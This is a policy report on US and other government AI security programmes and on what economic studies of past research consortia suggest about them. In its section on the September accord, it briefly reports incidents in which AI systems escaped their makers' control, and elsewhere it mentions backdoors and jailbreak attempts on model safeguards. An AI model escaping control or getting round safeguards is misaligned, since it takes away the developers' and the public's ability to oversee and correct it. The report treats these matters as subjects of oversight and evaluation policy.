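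Each member signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard American contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. The government can contribute staff, equipment and facilities under such a contract, but cannot pay the partner. Members paid $1,000 a year, and NIST expected them to bring expertise, models, data or products, to support the consortium's computing and other infrastructure, and to host researchers and workshops.

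Most small charities could afford that fee, and it is trivial for Apple. If all of the about 280 organisations that eventually joined had paid it, NIST would have received about $280,000 a year, enough to employ one or two specialists. The consortium therefore depended on what members chose to contribute in kind.

The consortium's size makes free riding easier. If six companies share a cost equally and one leaves, the others' shares rise by 20%, compared with less than 0.4% if 280 share it. A large consortium can easily survive idle members, but for the same reason few members have much incentive to work hard.

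### Many members, few identifiable results

In 2023, NIST's tasks under Biden's executive order on AI included four that the consortium was supposed to help with:

- a companion to its AI risk management framework, covering generative AI
- guidance on watermarks and on proving that people made a piece of content
- guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do
- environments in which to test AI systems.

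NIST published the companion in July 2024 and a report on AI-generated content that November, both under its own name, so it is hard to separate the members' contribution from that of NIST's staff. In its May 2026 announcement, NIST credited the consortium with "laying a foundation for global AI metrology" (the science of measurement), but did not name any guideline, dataset or test that the members had completed.

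NIST designed the consortium partly as a "convening space" for discussion, so an output of two documents is more reasonable than it would be from 280 research partners. France's Confiance.ai produced 50 engineering tools with about 50 partners, but it had about €900,000 for each partner over four years. The difference in results probably owes more to paid engineering work than to the number of partners, although the comparison is rough because nobody has published a value for the American members' time, data and models.

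### The 2026 relaunch

In May 2026 the agency renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and invited more organisations to join. The consortium now aims to improve AI measurement, encourage innovation and promote the adoption of AI, particularly American AI. In its Federal Register notice (NIST, 2026), the agency based the change on Trump's 2025 executive order about removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and on the AI Action Plan that followed.

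The planned work changed less than the stated purpose. NIST said much of the earlier work would continue, and it set up six task groups.

| Task group | What it is meant to do |
|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Write "zero drafts", early versions of standards for private standards bodies to develop |
| Annotation | Support a toolkit for assessing the risks and effects of AI |
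| Evaluation and measurement methods | Identify the main gaps in the science of testing AI |
| BENGAL | Work with IARPA on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks |
| Documentation cards | Provide templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Share findings on how to test for these dangers |

All six groups still deal mainly with testing, risk or documentation. Three of them should produce something outsiders can use: draft standards, a toolkit and templates. The success of the other three will be harder to judge. The BENGAL group has the clearest intended users, since it aims to let intelligence analysts rely on language models.

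The consortium's current level of activity is less certain. In the May notice, NIST called its research "ongoing", but in its July *AI Consortium FAQs* it said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which implies that they had slowed or stopped. NIST also said it was restarting the chemical and biological group, so that group at least had lapsed. The consortium still exists and was recruiting in the summer of 2026, but it is unclear whether full activity resumed in August as planned.

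NIST screens applicants and accepts qualified ones in the order they apply, reviewing new applications about twice a year. Foreign organisations may apply. Existing members don't have to reapply, but they must sign an amended agreement. Each organisation must name everyone who will take part, including temporary helpers, and a new person cannot start until NIST has returned a signed amendment. These checks are slow for a group drafting documentation templates, though they are understandable for work on biological weapons.

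The amended agreement also restricts what members may say in public about the consortium. They can use a short approved text, which states that NIST does not endorse any product, and repost the agency's announcements. NIST asks to see members' opinion articles before publication so that its public affairs office can clear them.

The rule is partly justified, because the approved wording makes it harder for companies to treat membership as a mark of approval, as 360 did with its awards and designations in China. But it also discourages a university or union from saying publicly that a task group has achieved nothing or that companies dominate it. NIST could have banned claims of endorsement without limiting criticism.

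### Testing agreements with companies

Companies do not want to show unreleased models to their competitors, so a consortium is poorly suited to testing them. The AI Safety Institute therefore made separate agreements with individual developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, so that it could test them and discuss the risks with the companies.

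Under Biden, leading companies also made wider promises to share details of their models with the institute and follow the administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. These promises were voluntary, so the institute, like its British counterpart, could not require companies to hand over a model.

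The Associated Press compares the AI centre with the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, analyses the damage, publishes the data and sets national standards. Carmakers must meet those standards even if they decline to cooperate. The AI centre could test a model and publish its findings, but the law did not require the developer to act on them.

The centre may have more influence than its formal position suggests. The White House interrupted Britain's access to new models in September 2026 to put American tests first. The centre also has a role in the administration's framework for testing advanced models before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A company that sells to the government, or fears new rules, has reason to cooperate when the president's staff are interested in the tests. That incentive could weaken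 quickly if the White House's priorities changed.

### Three names and a small budget

In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the new name does not mean the centre studies only systems more capable than people.

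The wording has spread through the government since Trump signed an executive order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" on 29 September. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), an introductory page, now explains that NASA is updating its communications to match. Older documents from the same centre use different names for both the organisation and its subject.

Changes of leadership have probably disrupted the centre more than changes of name. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head and was still doing both jobs in November. A temporary head can keep tests running but is less able to recruit specialists or negotiate long-term access to models.

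The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's institute. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge offered almost three times as much in prizes alone. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The centre therefore has to choose which models and dangers to examine, and may need free access and technical help from the companies whose models it tests.

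By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company would face more scrutiny as a result, but a respected government test could reassure its customers and would apply to its rivals too. Such a test might also help OpenAI argue against stricter rules. If the money were public rather than a gift from OpenAI, the centre would not have to please a company to keep its budget.

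### When the reports stopped

In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It pointed instead to Trump's wider plans for AI and a report he had commissioned on the technology's risks.

A testing body sometimes has good reason to keep a result private. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a cyberattack could help real attackers, and a company may share more if it knows its secrets are safe. But the centre could publish its main findings without the dangerous details. Without those findings, a hospital or a foreign government choosing a model has to rely on the developer's own account, and outside researchers cannot check the centre's methods.

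On 24 November the centre released a draft guide for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability people gain from using AI. If 10% of novices complete a laboratory task using ordinary reference materials and 25% complete it when they also have an AI model, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

Uplift studies are a valuable subject for a government tester because they directly test what a novice can do with a model's knowledge. Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of biological and chemical risks did not establish this. Uplift studies are also expensive, since researchers have to recruit enough people to distinguish a real effect from chance. A shared method would let researchers compare results.

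Comments on the draft are open until 22 February 2027. It shows that the centre can still publish research methods, but a testing guide does not replace a report on how a particular model performed.

### Closer to the president

In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a Reuters summary of a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which includes NIST and the centre.

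The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November, citing two anonymous former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In both accounts, control was moving towards the White House, but it is unclear how far the formal transfer has gone. An informal arrangement is harder for Congress to oversee, because no order or organisation chart records who can change a decision.

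Critics fear that the White House will politicise judgements about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or tone down findings that would embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should make policy on such powerful technology. The fear is reasonable because the administration wants American AI companies to grow quickly, and an unfavourable report could slow one of them down.

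Supporters of the move think closeness to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, and it has had too little of both. If a test finds a serious danger, staff who report to Kratsios and Cairncross may also get a quick decision, whereas a small unit inside a standards agency might struggle to get attention.

These views are compatible, since the centre could gain influence within government and lose credibility outside it. But the benefits are still mostly predictions. By early November there was no sign of a larger budget or a permanent director. The move cannot fully explain why the reports stopped, because Congress was asking about them before the October plan became public. But if Lutnick's invitation dates from April, White House officials may have been involved by then.

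### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety agreement after a series of incidents in which AI systems had escaped their makers' control. The signatories included Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and Anthropic and Nvidia also took part in the White House meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The companies promised four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits, and scrutiny by their boards of directors. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also describes a voluntary agreement with these elements. Several layers are better than one because a board may ask about a problem that engineers have learned to ignore. But only the external audits clearly involve someone from outside the company. Their value depends on who chooses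 the auditor, what the auditor may see, and whether anyone else can read the findings.

Trump called for "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms for companies as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. By early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises. A company could therefore interpret "internal controls" loosely, and outsiders would have no agreed standard for challenging it.

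In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Its job is to put the accord into practice, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and Trump's "AI czar", may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

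American finance already has such a body in FINRA, a private organisation that writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel those who break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair, supervises it. An AI version could draw on the companies' expertise and update its standards faster than a government agency. However, FINRA has authority because most brokers must belong to it and a public regulator can overrule it. Without those two features, a group of six AI companies would have little power over a member that chose to leave.

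The Force held its first meeting by mid-October and commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It also asked the administration official Emil Michael to set up ways to report incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Incident reports could provide the first real check on the accord, because a serious failure would give officials a reason to ask which of the promised controls had been in place. They will work less well if each company decides what counts as an incident.

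CAISI would be an obvious choice to check the external audits, since it already tests models and has no product to sell. It would need more staff, and probably legal authority to see what the auditors saw. The White House is considering whether to turn the accord into binding rules, which could provide that authority.

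## What measured studies of similar programmes found

Economists measure what a research programme achieved by comparing the companies that took part with similar companies that did not. The AI security programmes in China, France, Britain and the United States are too young for this, and several have too few participants. But they share features with older programmes in chipmaking, defence and manufacturing, some of which economists have studied this way.

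### The American chip consortium

In 1987, 14 American chipmakers that were losing market share to Japanese producers formed SEMATECH, a consortium to improve semiconductor manufacturing. The US Defense Department, which did not want to depend on foreign chips, paid nearly half of the annual budget of about $200 million. Each member contributed 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent about 220 of the 400 technical staff, who worked at a shared site in Texas for between six months and two and a half years. By comparison, NIST's AI consortium charged its members only $1,000 a year.

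Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two explanations of what SEMATECH did. Under the commitment explanation, members agree to fund research that helps the whole industry and that none would fund alone, so their total research spending should rise. Under the sharing explanation, members do research once, together, that each would otherwise have done separately, so their total research spending should fall.

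Irwin and Klenow compared six members of Sematech with 65 other American semiconductor companies, using accounts from 1970 to 1993. Members' research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, while other companies' spending rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. After allowing for each company's usual spending, its age and the ups and downs of the industry, they estimated that membership had lowered research spending by about 1.4% of sales. In 1991 this was roughly $300 million for the members in their sample, which spent $2.2 billion on research that year.

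The $300 million cut in members' research spending doesn't show whether the $100 million of public money was well spent, because spending can fall with or without a loss of knowledge. If 14 companies each spend $10 million testing the same machine, a consortium could test it once for $10 million and share the results. Spending would fall by $130 million, and the companies would learn just as much. But the members could also have cut their research because each expected the others to do the work, and then the industry would have learned less.

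Irwin and Klenow favoured the sharing explanation. Of the five members that answered their survey, two said SEMATECH had let them spend less by making research more efficient, and three reported no effect. A real loss of research effort should eventually slow a company's productivity growth, but the productivity estimates were too imprecise to show whether this had happened. Irwin and Klenow also argued that sharing does not justify a subsidy, because companies that save money by pooling research should be willing to do so without one.

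Comparing members with non-members also cannot show whether SEMATECH changed what the non-members did. At first, equipment makers that developed products with SEMATECH's help could not sell them to non-members for a year. Non-members and the equipment makers objected strongly, and the consortium suspended the rule in late 1991, although members could still get new equipment six to nine months early. More outsiders could then benefit from the research, so the gap between members and non-members became a worse measure of its value.

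### Errors in the SEMATECH estimate

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data for *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003) and could not reproduce many of the results. Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of figures in their main table. They had also misreported the estimate that counted every company equally. It should have been about a hundredth of its published size, or practically zero. A version that gave larger companies more weight still showed a fall in research spending of about 1.5% of sales.

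The comparison group was also mixed, since 12 of the 71 companies were not directly involved in producing semiconductors. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, but the estimates remained uncertain and changed with the method and the choice of companies. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH seemed to have reduced its members' research spending somewhat. They did not think this showed whether the subsidy was justified.

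Sharing research costs can lead companies to do more research. Suppose two companies each need the same preliminary research, which costs 60, before they can spend 30 on their own product, which will earn 80. Alone, each would spend 90 to earn 80, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends 60 to earn 80, so both go ahead, and total research spending rises from zero to 120. A common set of security tests could work this way if several companies need it before they can build their own defences.

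The most convincing evidence in SEMATECH's favour is that its members kept it going after public funding ended in 1996, and paid more than they had before. They evidently thought it was worth the money, which is harder to dispute than a statistical estimate. Their decision does not show that the public got good value, or that the companies would have formed the consortium without a subsidy in 1987. Three members had already left by early 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had turned from developing manufacturing processes to giving grants to equipment makers. Similar evidence for Confiance.ai would be whether members keep paying for the association that now maintains its tools.

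### When Japanese consortia raised patenting

SEMATECH was a single consortium, so its results could reflect its leaders or its timing. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Branstetter and Sakakibara studied about 145 consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each consortium's goals to categories of patents. This let the researchers count patents in the technology each consortium was meant to advance, and compare participants with other research-intensive Japanese companies.

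In a simple comparison, participants had about 63% more patents than non-participants in the year a consortium began, even after allowing for earlier patents. Joint research could hardly have produced so many inventions so quickly, so much of that gap probably comes from differences between the companies. Branstetter and Sakakibara then ran a stricter test, which compared the change in each participant's patents over time with the change among non-participants, and found a gain of about 5%. They used US patents for this test because Japanese companies usually applied abroad only for their more promising inventions.

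In the simple comparison, the participants' lead shrank to about 14% eight years after the start, then jumped to 86% a year later. Half of the consortia ended after four to eight years. Until 1990, the government usually assigned patents from joint research to the consortium itself, so a company had reason to hold back a useful discovery until the consortium ended. Some companies may also have needed those years to build on what they had learned. If holding back discoveries was the main reason for the late jump, China's plan to make companies in major state projects put their technology into national pools may also lead them to hold back discoveries.

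Branstetter and Sakakibara also examined which kinds of consortium did best.

| Feature of the consortium | How they measured it | Link with patenting |
|---|---|---|
| Similar technical expertise | Overlap between members' patents | More patents in every test |
| Direct competition between members | Share of a company's markets in which it met other members | Fewer patents in the main tests, but often too imprecise to be sure |
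| Basic research | Survey of research managers | More patents |
| Central management | Survey of research managers | No clear effect |
| Members from many industries | Survey of research managers | Fewer patents, but no clear effect once they allowed for basic research |
| Larger budget | Official budget | Little or no effect |

In one test, consortia whose members were one standard deviation closer in expertise than average had about 14% more patents. A one-standard-deviation increase in competition between members was associated with about 8% fewer patents.

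The finding on budgets is the least certain. Branstetter and Sakakibara had to assume that members shared each budget equally, and they knew from interviews that companies often ran their own parallel research when a technology looked profitable. Poor spending data can hide a real effect, so the finding doesn't establish that money makes no difference, although a bigger grant probably won't do much to improve a badly designed consortium.

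Leading AI developers have one of the two main advantages, similar expertise, so they could learn a lot from one another. They lack the other because they compete for the same customers, unlike Renault and Air Liquide in Confiance.ai. Rivals may cooperate better on basic questions, such as how to measure deception in a model, than on a product that one of them could sell next year. This is consistent with the Japanese results, but nobody has tested it on AI companies.

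Patents are also a poor measure of AI security. A consortium that gives away a good testing tool may never patent it, and a company can patent a defence that does not work. An earlier study, *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997), found that participating companies often also spent more on research, while SEMATECH's members apparently spent less. A change in research spending therefore does not show whether a consortium succeeded unless the evaluator also knows what the companies learned.

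### Who should choose the problem

A government that leads a research collaboration has to decide how closely to specify what it wants. The US Air Force used two approaches side by side in its research grants for small businesses. In conventional competitions, officials named a specific technology, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also held open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

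Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared companies that won US Air Force grants with applicants that narrowly missed. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the Air Force funded those above a cutoff that depended on the money available. Companies just above and below the cutoff should be much alike, so a later difference between them is probably due to the award. The main sample contains 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not won one of the grants before. The researchers followed them until early 2023.

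The table shows how winning changed a company's chances, in percentage points.

| Later outcome | Officials specified the technology | Company proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| A defence contract outside the grant programme | No clear effect | +11.4 |
| Venture capital investment | No clear effect | +12 |
| A patent | A fall, on weak evidence | +8.9 |
| A highly original patent | No clear effect | +7 |
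| More grants from the same programme | A rise, on weak evidence | No clear effect |

The open awards did better although they were smaller, at about $50,000 for three months compared with $150,000 for nine. The estimates are rough. Howell and colleagues warn that the effect on defence contracts could lie anywhere in a wide range, though it is very unlikely to be zero.

Open competitions also attracted different companies. *USAF's new open topic approach to SBIRs and STTRs producing positive results* (Ballard, 2022) reports US Government Accountability Office figures showing that nearly 43% of the 1,001 companies with open awards were new to federal contracts, compared with 14% of the 771 with conventional awards. The open competitions might therefore have done better simply because younger and more ambitious companies entered them.

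Howell and colleagues tested in several ways whether the choice of companies explained the result. Allowing for a company's age, size and technology made little difference. Among 507 companies that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one, an open award raised the chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points. They also used software to measure how much the proposals in each conventional competition differed, as a sign of how specific the competition was. Winners of the less specific competitions later produced more and better patents than winners of the narrow ones. The choice of companies probably explains part of the result, but not all of it.

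The two kinds of competition also differed in that a company with an open award had to look for a part of the Air Force that might want to buy its technology. Some of the gain in contracts may come from that search rather than from the freedom to choose a subject. SBTC (2022), a trade group for small technology businesses, argued that the Air Force was neglecting useful technology from earlier grants because its programme offices did not know about it or had no incentive to adopt it. SBTC has an interest in making this argument because its members want more contracts. If it is right, though, matching companies with buyers would have improved the conventional grants too.

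The study also tracks companies rather than inventions, so a later contract counts as a success even if it is for a different technology. For example, the rocket company Aevum won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract that September. Three months of research is unlikely to have led to the contract so soon. Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers should remove most such coincidences from the average, but it cannot show that the military got better equipment. Two of the researchers had ties to the funder. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell served as an unpaid government employee for the study.

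Open competitions suit security tools that companies already sell or could sell. Howell and colleagues think the competitions worked partly because companies adapted commercial products that defence officials had not known about. A ministry that wants to detect deepfakes is in a similar position, because companies that already sell detection tools know what is possible.

Competitions that let companies choose the problem are less suited to a subject like TrojAI's hidden backdoors, because few companies would have proposed a detector that had no customers. A government that raises such a problem itself can still describe it broadly, as the better conventional competitions did, or set a specific problem and let entrants choose the method, as DARPA did in the AI Cyber Challenge.

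### Tax cuts for research in China

When companies do most of the research, governments often support them through the tax system. China's InnoCom programme gives qualifying high-tech companies a tax rate of 15%, compared with a standard rate that has been 25% since 2008. To qualify, small companies must spend at least 6% of their sales on research, medium-sized ones 4% and large ones 3%.

A company just below the threshold can cut its tax bill substantially by reporting slightly more research spending. Suppose a large company has sales of 300 million yuan and a taxable profit of 30 million, and spends 2.9% of sales, or 8.7 million, on research. If it reports another 0.3 million, it reaches 3% and its tax bill falls from 7.5 million to about 4.5 million. It can do this by carrying out more research or by reclassifying 0.3 million of travel and office costs as research.

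*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied tax records covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Unusually many reported research spending at or just above the tax cut's threshold for companies of their size. The researchers used companies further from the thresholds to estimate what spending would have been without the tax cut. In 2011, the programme raised reported research spending by about 25% among large companies near their threshold, 17% among medium-sized ones and 10% among small ones.

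Until 2008, foreign-owned companies had their own tax breaks, and the large ones did not cluster at the threshold. When they lost those breaks, they began to cluster at exactly 3%, which is hard to explain by anything except the tax cut.

Chinese accounts list research as one kind of administrative expense. Chen and colleagues found that other administrative expenses fell abruptly at the point where companies qualified. For large companies the drop was 0.8% of sales, more than a quarter of the 3% they needed to spend on research. Their reported sales showed no similar break. The researchers then built a model in which each company chooses between doing more research and relabelling other costs as research, and fitted it to the records. They estimated that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabelled.

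The exact figure depends on the model. Some companies may have moved money from administration into real research, or begun to count research they had previously overlooked. The other three-quarters paid for real research, but companies would have done much of it without the tax cut. The additional research is what remains after subtracting both the relabelled costs and the research that companies would have done anyway.

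The programme may still have been worthwhile. Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling a company's real research raises its productivity by about 9%. They calculate that the programme breaks even for society if doubling average research across the economy also raises companies' productivity by 6.9% through spillovers. Other economists have often estimated spillovers larger than this. Chen and colleagues also find that a threshold can be better value than an ordinary tax credit when relabelling is common, because inspectors can concentrate on the companies that claim the special rate.

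Companies could relabel other spending as "AI security" even more easily than as "research". They could count the staff who remove illegal posts, the cost of complying with content rules, or an ordinary firewall around a data centre. A government that wants a particular tool can avoid some of this relabelling by paying for a result it can test, as DARPA did. For work without a clear test, it will need auditors who understand the research.

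Crowding out is a separate problem, in which companies do real research with a grant but spend less of their own money on research. *The allocation and effectiveness of China's R&D subsidies* (Boeing, 2016) compared listed Chinese companies that received research grants between 2001 and 2006 with similar companies that did not. Grants displaced some of the companies' own spending at first but had no clear effect on it later. The study did not find this displacement among high-tech companies or those that had received grants repeatedly. That is mildly encouraging for AI security, where most companies are high-tech, but the data are twenty years old and the listed companies of that time had much less money than today's large AI developers.

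### Sponsors and findings

The best evidence on how sponsors affect findings comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by source of funding. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than other studies to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reported that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

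Sponsored studies did not do worse on most of the standard checks for bias, so looking for careless methods would not have revealed the problem. Part of the gap may exist because manufacturers pay only for trials of drugs that already look promising, and the review cannot separate this from influence over the research. But a sponsor can also compare its product with a weak rival treatment, or measure the outcome on which its product does best, in an otherwise careful trial.

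AI companies have similar choices when they test their own models or pay someone else to do it. If each attempt to get around a model's safeguards has a 1% chance of success, a tester who makes five attempts will get through about 5% of the time, but one who makes 500 will almost certainly succeed. A developer can therefore strongly influence the verdict just by setting the number of attempts, even if the tester reports the results honestly.

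The medical figures do not apply directly to the Alignment Project. OpenAI gave money to a government institute, which chose the researchers, and most of the projects do not test an OpenAI product. The figures are more relevant when a developer hires an evaluator for a new model and can decide whether to hire that evaluator again. Medical researchers have to register many trials in advance, so that others can see whether they changed the outcome they were measuring. AI evaluators could similarly publish the number of attempts and the standard for failure before testing, while keeping any dangerous details private.

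### How AI security differs

These studies needed many companies. Howell and colleagues had more than two thousand, and Chen and colleagues had hundreds of thousands. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models. Suppose a government chose three of six such companies at random for a programme. Even if the programme had no effect, those three would later have the three best security records one time in 20. With four companies and two places, the chance would be one in six. A real effect would therefore be visible only if every chosen company did better than every other company, and governments do not choose such companies at random anyway.

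Smaller companies and universities are easier to study than large AI companies, and the older evidence applies better to them. A $50,000 grant can change what a start-up does for several months. It would make no difference to OpenAI or Google, which are more likely to respond to a legal requirement, access to classified information or pressure from customers. The older studies did not measure the effects of any of these.

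Timing is another difficulty. The participants' lead in Japan was largest nine or more years after the consortia began, so an evaluation that stopped at year eight would have missed much of it. But AI security tools can become obsolete much sooner. General coding agents caught up with the AI Cyber Challenge's repair systems within a year of the final. A late evaluation may therefore judge a tool that nobody uses any more.

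AI security is also harder to measure than chipmaking. Evaluators can at least count patents, contracts and research spending, though these are imperfect measures of innovation. But security mainly aims to prevent incidents, and a company may report no incidents because its defences are good, because nobody attacked it, or because it failed to notice an attack. Attackers also adapt to a defence once they know about it, whereas a better method of making chips still works after competitors have read the patent.

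Testing tools on planted problems, as the AI Cyber Challenge and TrojAI did, avoids some of these difficulties and can show that one tool works better than another. But to learn whether the programme itself made a difference, an evaluator would also have to know what the teams would have built without it.

Britain's AI Security Institute is well placed to make the same kind of comparison as Howell and colleagues, at very little cost. It shortlisted 101 proposals for the Alignment Project and funded 60, which leaves 41 teams that came close. The institute could ask all of them two years later whether they had done the research, who had paid for it, and whether anyone had used the results.

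If about half the teams in each group had gone ahead, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 20 percentage points, so the survey could detect a large effect but would probably miss one the size of the Air Force's 11 points. The funded teams also had better proposals on average, which could skew the comparison, and there would be too few teams near the funding cutoff to compare only those. For a better estimate, the institute would have to combine several rounds of grants, or work with funders in other countries that keep the same records on the applicants they reject.
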